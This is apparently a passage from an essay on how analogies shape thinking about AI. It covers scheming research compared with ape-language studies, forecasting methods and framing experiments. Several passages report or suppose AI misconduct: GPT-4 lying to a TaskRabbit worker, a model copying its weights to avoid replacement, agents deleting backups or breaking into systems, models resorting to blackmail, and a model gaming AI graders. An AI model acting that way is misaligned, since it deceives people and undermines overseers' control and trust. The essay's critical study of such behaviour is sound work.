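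Stricter tests can also show that an animal has an ability. In the late 1980s, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave a bonobo named Kanzi 660 spoken requests, many of them combinations he hadn't heard before. He carried out about 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl, and he did about as well when he couldn't see the speaker. This is much better evidence of understanding than an anecdote about a swan, though it doesn't show that he could produce sentences, which was Terrace's question.

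### Claims that a model is scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares the ape studies with recent research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It argues that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing for. It finds the same weaknesses in studies of scheming, many of which also lack proper control conditions and describe a model's outputs in terms of what the model wants or believes.

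In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit to get help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. Many retellings leave out that the testers had suggested TaskRabbit and that a person operated the browser for the model. GPT-4 did produce the lie, but the episode is poor evidence that it would have set out to deceive anyone on its own.

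Suppose a model in a test reads that its developer will replace it, then copies its own weights to another server. Several explanations fit this behavior, and they lead to different predictions, so a control can help distinguish them.

| Explanation | Change to the test | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The model is protecting itself | Say that the developer will replace some other system | Copying stops |
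| The model is following an instruction to reach its goal at any cost | Delete the instruction | Copying stops or becomes rare |
| The model is continuing a familiar story about rogue AI | Give the same facts as dull office records | Copying becomes rarer |

More than one of these explanations may be partly true, so a tester would need to run each version many times. The results would show which circumstances lead to the copying, but not whether the model has desires like ours.

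Someone responsible for a computer network may find this discussion irrelevant. If an agent deletes the backups, they are gone whether it was scheming, obeying a badly worded instruction or acting out a story. Likewise, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, however we describe their motives. I agree as far as stopping the harm is concerned, and a company shouldn't wait for a theory of machine motives before it takes away an agent's access.

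The cause also matters for predicting what the model will do next. Rewording the instruction may fix the problem if the model was following it, but if training has given the model a lasting tendency to avoid replacement, rewording may only hide the problem until replacement comes up again. Summerfield and colleagues want more rigorous research on scheming, which is compatible with taking the danger seriously. Developers could fix the wrong thing if they wrongly attribute a motive to the model or wrongly rule one out.

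### The "mere machine"

People who distrust the comparison with a human mind often say that AI is just a machine, or just a parrot. That, too, is a comparison, with lawn mowers and calculators as its source, and it can fail in the same ways. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls this way of thinking "mechanomorphism". (Freire and colleagues use the word for the reverse, attributing machine-like properties to things that aren't machines.)

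The supplement's main example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov. When an interviewer asked him in 1989 whether a computer would ever be world champion, he called the idea ridiculous and said, "A machine will always remain a machine". He believed surpassing human intelligence took intuition and imagination. In 1996, IBM's Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Kasparov won that match but lost the next one, in 1997.

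Deep Blue, as Kasparov said, lacked the kind of intuition human players rely on. It searched well over a hundred million positions a second and judged each by fairly simple rules. Moves that a human finds through insight often work because of what happens many turns later, so a deep enough search finds some of them too. Kasparov was wrong to conclude that the machine would play badly without intuition. The supplement compares his reasoning to expecting a robotic arm to fail because it has no blood.

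His intuition still had some value. Today's best chess programs combine search with a neural network that evaluates positions without looking ahead, and they play much better than Deep Blue did. The comparison with humans suggested a useful component but didn't show that it was necessary.

People also expect ordinary machines to be consistent. A calculator that gets a sum right today will get it right tomorrow, but AI agents are much less dependable. ShellBench tests them on everyday jobs involving email, calendars and bills, and runs each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, yet it succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. Someone who saw an agent succeed once and expected it to be as reliable as a calculator would often be disappointed.

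The supplement also rejects the comparison of an AI system to a runaway lawn mower, which destroys things because it blindly carries out an instruction. It argues that a system good enough at predicting the world would know what its operators meant, and the danger is that it won't care. But the claim that AI will be indifferent to people needs separate evidence about what training produces, because it doesn't follow from rejecting both the human and the lawn mower as models.

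It is also unclear whether understanding instructions always comes with other abilities. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also says that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, so it may sometimes identify what the user wants but do something else. A tester could try to find out whether the model misunderstood by asking it to state the user's aim before it starts. If it states the aim correctly and then works toward something else, it probably didn't misunderstand.

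## Turning a comparison into a forecast

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a small team of academics on a course in decision making for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long the team would need to prepare a proposal for the Ministry of Education, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member with a lot of experience with new curricula to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and he thought the present team was probably below average. Green and Armstrong (2004) retell this story in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* and add that the project took eight years.

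The man already knew about the other teams when he gave his estimate, but he didn't use that knowledge until Kahneman asked about them. Kahneman had led him to use a method that forecasters call reference class forecasting. It is the most demanding of the three uses of analogy that Matthew Barnett distinguished, because the comparison has to supply cases, not just an explanation or a picture.

### Counting the cases

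Yann LeCun's comparison of AI with a leader's clever staff is a good one to try this on. He said most advisers don't try to take the leader's job, which is a claim about a rate, but he didn't count any advisers.

A forecaster would start by defining an outcome that can be counted, such as a minister taking control of the government without the ruler's consent within ten years of appointment. Two historians could usually agree on whether that happened, whereas "disloyalty" is too vague to count. Before looking at how the cases turned out, the forecaster should also write down a rule for which ones to include, such as "all chief ministers of European monarchies from 500 to 1800". This rule includes Pepin, who deposed the Frankish king, but also the many ministers whom few people remember because they served for a while and retired.

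Suppose a historian finds 400 such ministers, 12 of whom took over. (These numbers are invented.) The base rate is 12/400, or 3%, and the odds of a takeover are 12 to 388. Last, the forecaster adjusts for relevant differences, such as the fact that nobody can send an AI system to prison. If she thinks the differences triple the odds, they become 36 to 388, which is a probability of about 8%. If she thinks they multiply the odds by 30, the probability is 48%. She can't get the multiplier from the count, so she should state it separately and give her reasons, to let other people dispute it.

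A count of zero is also easy to misread. If an outcome has a probability *p* in each of *n* independent cases, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Someone might say that no AI system has ever seized power, so the risk must be negligible. But even ten years of capable AI agents without a takeover would have a 5% chance of happening if the yearly risk were

1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

so a clean record of that length can't rule out a risk of 26% a year. It doesn't show that the risk is anywhere near that high either. And next year's systems will differ from the ones in the record.

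### An experiment on structured analogies

People often stop looking for comparisons once they have found one that suits them. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales, which it considered the closest match. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

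Green and Armstrong tested whether a more structured search leads to better forecasts. They sent experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, each with three to six possible outcomes. The conflicts included a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a standoff between two countries over a dam. Some experts picked the outcome they expected. Others listed similar conflicts they knew of, noted the similarities and differences, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and said which of the possible outcomes it suggested. The researchers used the outcome suggested by the highest-rated conflict as the forecast.

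| Source of the forecast | Correct on average |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, where the expert gave at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Structured analogies did better than unaided judgment in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where structured analogies were correct 57% of the time and unaided judgment 73%. In the takeover bid both methods did worse than chance. The experts who had listed analogies also gave their own predictions, and 42% of these were correct. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted the expert's own analogies, 25% of the predictions were correct, compared with 45% when the researchers applied their rule to the same analogies.

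Experience and confidence were poor guides to accuracy. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less experience. In a related study by Green and Armstrong, high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and low-confidence forecasts were right 41% of the time, according to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

The evidence for the method is encouraging but limited. Eight conflicts is a small sample, and the 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. The researchers also didn't assign experts to the methods at random, so the people willing to fill in the longer questionnaire may already have been more careful.

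The experiment doesn't directly support counting cases, either. When the researchers used all of an expert's analogies, for example by choosing the outcome that most of them pointed to, accuracy fell to about 40%. But the experts had supplied only about two analogies per forecast, far too few for a base rate. The results support finding several cases, comparing them carefully and then forecasting the outcome that the closest one implies. An expert on takeover bids may have lived through a few of them, but nobody has lived through the arrival of a superintelligence, so we shouldn't expect anything like 60% accuracy from experts who make analogies about it.

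### Hanson's 59 abstractions

The economist Robin Hanson has pointed out a more basic difficulty. We usually predict how something new will behave by treating it as an example of a broader category. This works badly if the new thing fits an unusually wide range of categories, because people who start from different categories reach different conclusions. Hanson thinks this has happened with human-level AI.

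The choice of category can easily matter more than the counting. Suppose a forecaster considers two reference classes for whether people will lose control of AI. Among major inventions, people lost control in 1% of cases, and among encounters between societies of very unequal power, the weaker side lost control in 60%. (These rates are also invented.) If she gives the encounters a weight *w*, her forecast is

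*w* × 0.60 + (1 − *w*) × 0.01

This comes to about 7% with *w* at 10% and about 31% with *w* at 50%. She could improve both counts for years and still have most of her uncertainty, because it comes from *w*.

To compare the categories systematically, Hanson collected 59 abstractions that someone might think relevant to human-level AI, and had five large language models score each from 0 to 100 for "match" and "power". Match is how well future AI fits the abstraction, and power is how much we know about things that fit it, and so how well we can predict them. He ranked the abstractions by match multiplied by power, using the median scores. He also asked the models which abstractions people with a high P(doom), meaning a high estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, rely on more than other people do. The nine that stood out did not rank especially high in his ranking.

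The exercise is useful because it reminds people of comparisons they have overlooked. Someone who has only thought of AI as a new species can find dozens of alternatives in the list. It also makes sense to judge how closely a category fits AI separately from its predictive power, since a category can fit closely and still tell us little if nobody understands its other members.

But the scores are the opinions of five models that learned from much of the same writing, so their agreement may show only that an idea is common in that writing. Multiplying the scores also lets power make up for a poor match. An abstraction with 90 for power and 40 for match gets 3,600, the same as one with 60 for both. But if the match is low because AI lacks the mechanism at work in the other cases, our knowledge of those cases won't help. To get a forecast from the scores, someone would still have to work out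 what each abstraction implies, and two near the top could imply opposite outcomes.

The low ranking of the nine abstractions is therefore weak evidence against the people who worry about catastrophe. The ranking depends on which abstractions the models attributed to those people, and an abstraction that fits badly in general may still fit in the respect that matters. The method could be tested by scoring abstractions for older inventions, such as radio, and checking whether those with high scores led to better predictions. Language models would be unsuitable for this scoring because their training data includes accounts of what radio did.

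### Thirteen risks and their precedents

An essay from January 2026 takes the opposite approach and collects cases that all support the same conclusion. It describes thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and gives historical precedents for each. Under unequal power, for instance, it tells how Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with a small force and many local allies, and how the British East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up ruling much of India. It also includes Sam Altman, who was back as OpenAI's chief executive within five days after the board dismissed him in November 2023.

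The essay's stated aim was to show that worries about superintelligence extend patterns we already see, and it achieves this. The single case of Cortés is enough to refute the claim that a small group could never take over a much larger society.

These precedents can't tell us how often such things happen, because the author chose them for how they ended. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, hoping for conquests like Cortés's, and only four of them are known to have survived. A count of Spanish expeditions would have to include his. Similarly, many boards have dismissed a chief executive who never came back. A collection of 30 successful takeovers could come from 40 attempts, a success rate of 75%, or from 4,000, a rate of less than 1%.

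The essay's length isn't much evidence either. The author wrote it with extensive help from AI, and a language model can supply precedents for almost any pattern, including technologies that caused alarm and turned out fine. A reader who wants to know how often one of the essay's thirteen patterns holds could still start from the essay, by turning that pattern into a rule and looking for cases that ended differently.

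### Simon's dates

We can also judge comparisons by checking forecasts whose deadlines have passed. In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Their program Logic Theorist had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do.

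They based their predictions on a comparison between computers and human minds, believing that both solve problems in the same basic way, by manipulating symbols. The predictions were specific enough to check. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after their deadline for a computer chess champion. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, in 1996, 28 years after their deadline for a computer to prove an important theorem. Simon's deadline for machines to do all human work passed in 1985. In late 2026, AI still couldn't do all of it, and even at office work the best models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its staff.

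Simon and Newell correctly predicted what computers would achieve in chess and mathematics, but they were very wrong about when. This was partly because they expected machine abilities to develop together, as human abilities tend to. In the 1950s, programs that could do logic were nowhere near able to recognize a face or carry a tray across a room.

Failed forecasts of human-level AI are a good reason to distrust an expert who is confident about a date, but they are almost no evidence of how much time is left. Skeptics often cite Simon as one of a long line of experts who said that such AI was about twenty years away and were wrong. This reference class is odd because, as long as no such AI exists, every forecast whose date has passed must have failed, whether the AI arrives next year or in 2200.

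### The brain as a measure of computing needs

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used the brain more quantitatively, to forecast transformative AI (TAI). According to Epoch AI, Cotra asked when a developer might be able to afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model", one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies were running. She divided this question into how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods and when someone could pay for it.

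For the first part, she treated the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence. It is hard to decide what counts as training a brain. If it is one person's life up to about age 32, the total is 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic), based on a brain performing 10^15 a second for 10^9 seconds. If it is all of evolution since the first neurons, the total is 10^41, based on her estimate of 10^25 operations a second across all the animals alive at a time, for 10^16 seconds. She also considered several options in between.

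| What the estimate is based on | Typical estimate, in operations | Weight Cotra gave it |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, multiplied by about 1,000 because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's | 10^27 | 5% |
| A neural network somewhat larger than the brain, trained as networks were in 2020 | 10^31 to 10^38 | 65% |
| The same computing power, but with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
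| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She left the last 10% for the possibility that all of these were too low. The range for neural networks is so wide mainly because she didn't know how long a model would have to act, from a second to several years, before anyone could tell whether it had done well.

She then assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years, that computing would get cheaper, and that developers would spend more. She reports in Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, that this gave a roughly 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050.

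In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this count includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only most of the models.

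So, on Cotra's figures, these models took at most about 100 times the computation of a human lifetime, and less than a hundred-thousandth of her lowest typical estimate for a neural network. It would be unfair to conclude that she was wrong by a factor of 100,000, for two reasons.

One reason is that she was estimating what a transformative model would require, and no Claude model has had an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution. Her report associated transformative AI with growth in the world economy rising from about 3% a year to about 30%, which hasn't happened. The other reason is that her estimates assume the methods of 2020. If methods became twice as efficient every two to three years, as she expected, 10^26 operations in 2026 would achieve as much as 4 to 8 times that many in 2020. If efficiency instead tripled every year (an invented rate), the factor would be 3^6, or 729.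 The Claude models would then correspond to about 7 × 10^28 operations in 2020, which is much closer to her lowest neural network estimate but still less than 1% of it.

The clear error in her forecast so far is the speed of progress it assumed. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) cites an analysis which found that she underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, meaning the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. That mistake has little to do with brains, and it would have made her dates too late even if her brain-based estimates had been perfect.

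*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the computation needed is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. That may well be true, but we can't measure the error until someone trains a transformative model. If an automated researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, and transforms the economy soon afterward, Cotra's median forecast will have been about twenty years too late.

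*“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits on when transformative AI might arrive. That is a more reasonable use of estimates that run from 10^24 to 10^41, although limits so far apart rule out very little. The brain seems most useful here as evidence that general intelligence doesn't need an impossible amount of computation, but that isn't enough to predict when transformative AI will arrive.

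### What people inferred from the parrot

The term "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper was about other problems with building ever larger models, including environmental damage, biases learned from huge collections of text, and the risk that readers will mistake fluent output for the words of someone who means them. They did not list problems that language models would never solve.

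Other people inferred such limits from the parrot metaphor. A parrot repeats what it has heard, so they concluded that a language model could only rearrange what people had already written. They also concluded that it would never reason or discover anything, which is a forecast even though it has no date.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak criticized the metaphor in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023). He accepts that it is true in one sense, since developers do train these models to reproduce the probabilities of text, and he grants that many of the paper's criticisms don't depend on it. His objection is that success at imitation is a poor measure of what a model can do. Developers measure imitation by the "loss", which is lower the better a model predicts text. If the loss is *L*, the model gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of

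e^(−*L*)

A smaller and a larger version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, had losses of 1.97 and 1.73, so these probabilities were about 14% and 18%. The larger version was only slightly better at parroting text, but it got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, compared with 9.2% for the smaller one.

Figures that Kaplan published in 2026 support this. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The tests weren't run under identical settings, so small differences may not mean much. Still, reinforcement learning can improve a model without making it better at predicting text. Barak's own example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict human moves, then played against itself until it surpassed the people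 it had imitated. Later versions learned without human games.

By late 2026, AI had exceeded the inferred limits in mathematics. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. That month, a system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the power of quantum computers. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was also proved with AI in November.

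No model could have copied these proofs, because nobody had written them. A defender of the metaphor might answer that the models still only recombined existing ideas. The Yang–Mills committee did say that the proof relied on earlier human work that OpenAI hadn't properly credited, but human mathematicians build on earlier work too. If recombining ideas can prove the Riemann hypothesis, we can't infer what a model is unable to do from the fact that it recombines ideas.

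The proofs don't show whether the models understand meaning in the sense Bender and her colleagues had in mind. A proof checker verifies each step by formal rules and would accept the same proof from a system that understood nothing. Their warning about fluent text applies whether or not the models understand meaning, because a reader can still mistake a theorem-proving model's confident guess for knowledge.

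## Finding out what a comparison does to its readers

Whether a comparison is sound doesn't determine whether it changes people's minds. Geoffrey Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub as a way to understand AI emotionally. To find out whether the comparison affects people that way, we need to study his audience rather than learn more about tigers.

A framing experiment could show how a comparison affects its readers. Half the participants, chosen at random, would read that AI is like a cute tiger cub that may want to kill you once it has grown. The other half would read that AI is fairly harmless now but may want to kill you once it is more capable. Everyone would then answer the same questions, such as how worried they are about AI or whether they would support a ban on superintelligence. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in age, politics and experience with AI. If their answers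 differ by more than chance would usually produce, the difference in wording is the likely cause.

Both versions have to make the same claims, because a framing effect is a change in people's judgment caused by how something is described, with the facts held constant. If the plain version left out the danger, the experiment would show whether a warning worries people, not whether the tiger comparison does.

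Researchers often report the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary within a group. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect with the usual statistical test, each group needs roughly

*n* = 16 / *d*²

people. An effect of 0.5 takes 64 people per group and an effect of 0.1 takes 1,600. A small experiment will therefore usually miss a small effect. When it does find one, it will tend to exaggerate it, since only an unusually large difference passes the test.

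### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Some read that crime was a beast and others that it was a virus. The "beast" readers were more likely to propose enforcement, such as more police, and the "virus" readers were more likely to propose social reform, such as better schools. In their follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, participants picked the policy they thought best from a list. The analysis included 939 people, and 42% of the "beast" readers chose enforcement, compared with 31% of the "virus" readers.

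Neither set of experiments included a version without a metaphor, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor had raised support for enforcement or the virus metaphor had lowered it. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) added a version that called crime a "problem". They also tried removing other phrases from the report, such as "defense systems have weakened", because they suspected these might be strengthening the metaphor's effect.

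They ran four experiments and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. The first three had only about 250 people each, and they calculated that each had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect. The fourth had 1,026 people, each scored from 0 to 2 by how many of their top two policies were enforcement rather than reform. The average scores were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

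In two of the experiments, Steen and colleagues also asked people about policies before they read the report. Support for enforcement rose after reading, whichever version people had read. In the American experiment it rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Steen and colleagues attribute this to reading about crime. But the first question was about the country's ten largest cities and the second was about Addison, where crime was rising fast, so the change of place may explain some of the increase.

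Thibodeau and Boroditsky answered in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). Their reply turned on one of the five policies, which was to develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach. In 2011, people had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). By 2014, a new group rated it 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore moved it from enforcement to reform, and applied the change to 876 answers from a new experiment of their own and from Steen's fourth. Their published counts give these percentages:

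| Neighborhood watch counts as | "Beast" readers who chose enforcement | "Virus" readers who chose enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 54% | 61% |
| Reform | 34% | 30% |

So the same answers show the metaphor having either the predicted effect or the opposite effect, depending on how researchers classify one ambiguous policy. The new ratings are a good reason to reclassify it, but a result that reverses with that one change is a shaky basis for a general claim about metaphors.

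Thibodeau and Boroditsky saw the problem and ran another experiment without that option, asking 521 people to choose between more street patrols and school reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of the "beast" readers and 53.4% of the "virus" readers. The reported *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the metaphor had no effect, is 0.039. An ordinary test of the difference between the percentages gives about 0.08, too high for most psychologists to count the result as a finding. Political party mattered much more, with 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats choosing patrols.

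They also argue that the metaphor works without people noticing, because it influenced those who couldn't remember it afterward as much as those who could. I don't think the data can support this, because the overall effect is already hard to detect, and a difference in its size between two subgroups would be even harder to detect.

Reviews that pool many experiments find that metaphors are slightly more persuasive than literal wording on average, but results vary a lot between experiments. Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote in 2011 that even a single word can have "a powerful influence". Later evidence better supports an effect of a few percentage points in some circumstances.

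### Human terms and plain terms

Critics of anthropomorphic language often assume that it changes how people see AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on Americans without a computer science background. They took excerpts from published articles and made two versions of each. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how large language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The edits changed verbs that suggest a human activity and also who was acting, so "AI is crafting content" might become "AI is being used to produce content".

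In this part of the experiment, 718 people each read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. They answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers compared how much each group's answers had changed. The 13 outcomes included beliefs about whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will match doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society.

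Hou and colleagues analyzed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are if the wording has an effect with how probable they are if it has none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it can support the conclusion that the wording has no effect. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favored no difference between the versions on 12 of the 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

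Three of those 12 outcomes measured how people divide responsibility for harm among the user, the developer and the AI. The results count somewhat against Parmy Olson's worry that describing AI in human terms shifts blame away from companies, although the participants read neutral explanations of the technology rather than news about an incident.

The experiment can't rule out a small effect. By the formula above, with about 360 people per group it had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.2 or more, but not one of 0.1. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this and add that even a small effect could matter if it reached millions of people.

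### Telling people what AI is like

A fifth group of 97 people in the same experiment read excerpts about the dangers of AI, including catastrophic risks, Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's tests in which models resorted to blackmail. Afterward, they viewed AI's effect on society much less favorably (the Bayes factor was about 147,000 to 1 in favor of a change). They also had less confidence in safety testing, but this evidence is weaker because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. The results were inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI changed, even though much of the reading was about that risk.

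So people's views can change within one sitting. But the researchers only measured how the same readers' answers changed, and did not compare this with the change in a group that had read something else.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with three videos, each under five minutes long, that had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. The middle part of one video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. In November 2024, 470 people watched one of the videos or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

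| Type of capacity | After the companion video | In the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The companion video raised the ratings, but the emotional rating was still only 2.15 out of 7, so most viewers evidently did not come away thinking that language models have rich inner lives. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned. Viewers seem to have extended the idea of a companion to qualities it hadn't mentioned, as Dedre Gentner's account of analogy would predict. People who watched the machine or tool video gave about the same ratings as people who watched no video, perhaps because most people already thought of language models as something like machines or tools.

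In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an invented AI assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion switches itself on when a cool breeze changes the room's temperature, and decides to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, it takes intense pleasure in the breeze. Other participants read that Corion could not do these things.

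On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the autonomous Corion's autonomy at 75 and the other Corion's at 12, which mainly confirms that they had paid attention to what they read. Describing Corion as autonomous also raised their ratings of its mind in general (*d* = 1.47), and describing it as sentient raised them even more (*d* = 2.14). Each description also made people think Corion had more of the other quality, so someone who hears only that an AI has feelings may conclude that it also makes its own decisions.

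### From beliefs about a mind to fear, reliance and policy

Effects were much smaller when Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI is a threat. The effect size *d* is easier to picture as the probability that a randomly chosen person who read about the autonomous Corion gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group. With no effect, this probability would be 50%. The conversion assumes that answers follow a bell curve.

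| What people rated | *d* | Probability of a higher rating after reading about autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Corion's mind, experiment 1 | 1.47 | 85% |
| Threat from AI, experiment 1 | 0.28 | 58% |
| Threat from AI, experiment 4 | About 0.11 | 53% |

The last row comes from the largest experiment, with 1,451 people. I calculated its *d* from the published test result. Autonomy raised the sense of threat in all three experiments that tested it, so the effect is probably real but slight.

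Support for banning advanced AI hardly changed. Autonomy had no detectable effect on it in any experiment. Sentience increased support in one experiment, reduced it in the next and made no difference in the last and largest. Chance is the simplest explanation for this pattern, though Pauketat and colleagues also suggest that the release of ChatGPT between experiments may have changed how people reacted.

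It may seem odd that a description can increase fear of AI and leave support for a ban unchanged, since people who feel more threatened do tend to favor bans. In the fourth experiment the correlation between the two was 0.58. But suppose that the whole correlation exists because fear leads people to support bans. An increase of 0.11 standard deviations in fear would then raise support by only

0.58 × 0.11 = 0.06

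standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small would take roughly 4,000 people per group. An effect that shrinks at each step from belief to fear to policy soon becomes too small for an ordinary experiment to find.

The videos also did little to change behavior. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 604 new people, who also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and Theta was often wrong. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% after no video. These differences could easily be due to chance.

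The one exception involved responses in which Theta contradicted itself, for example by stating that people can dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there. Participants overall agreed with these responses 62% of the time, but those who had watched the machine video agreed 57% of the time. Thinking of a language model as a machine may make people slightly more alert to its mistakes, but I would want to see this result repeated before relying on it.

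People who see more of a mind in a system don't necessarily trust it more. In the first experiment, people who had watched the companion video trusted the output of language models less than those who had watched the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77 out of 7).

### Why the results differ

The difference between changing the wording and changing the claims seems to explain the most. Hou and colleagues changed the wording but kept the claims fixed, and this had almost no effect. The companion video and the descriptions of Corion told people something new about what an AI is or can do. Hou's experiment is the best evidence for this explanation because it tested both kinds of text on similar participants, with similar amounts of reading, and only the text with alarming content clearly changed people's views.

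Length of exposure doesn't explain the pattern. Hou's participants read seven or eight pages and barely reacted to the wording, whereas a video of under five minutes changed how people rated language models. But every participant had only one session, so these experiments didn't measure the effect of hearing human terms for years.

A study's conclusions depend on which outcome it measures. If Chen and colleagues had measured only agreement with Theta, they might have concluded that calling a model a companion has almost no effect. Pauketat and colleagues' descriptions would have seemed very effective if the study had asked only about Corion's mind. A reader told that "framing changes how people see AI" needs to know which question the participants answered and what it was about. In the Corion study, people rated the mind of one invented assistant but the threat from AI in general, and they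 may not have thought Corion was typical.

People's existing beliefs may also matter. Nobody had an opinion about Corion beforehand, but 89% of Hou's participants had used a chatbot, so a few changed verbs had to alter impressions they had already formed. Chen's second experiment offers some support for this idea. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated language models' cognitive capacities after working through Theta's answers gave them 5.41, while those who rated them before gave them 5.83. Average ratings of these capacities had also fallen from 5.58 to 5.22 in the nine months since the first experiment, although the models had improved.

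To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test them in the same experiment. They could give people the same claim with and without a comparison, about a familiar chatbot and about an invented one, and ask everyone about the chatbot's mind, its dangers and which policies they support.

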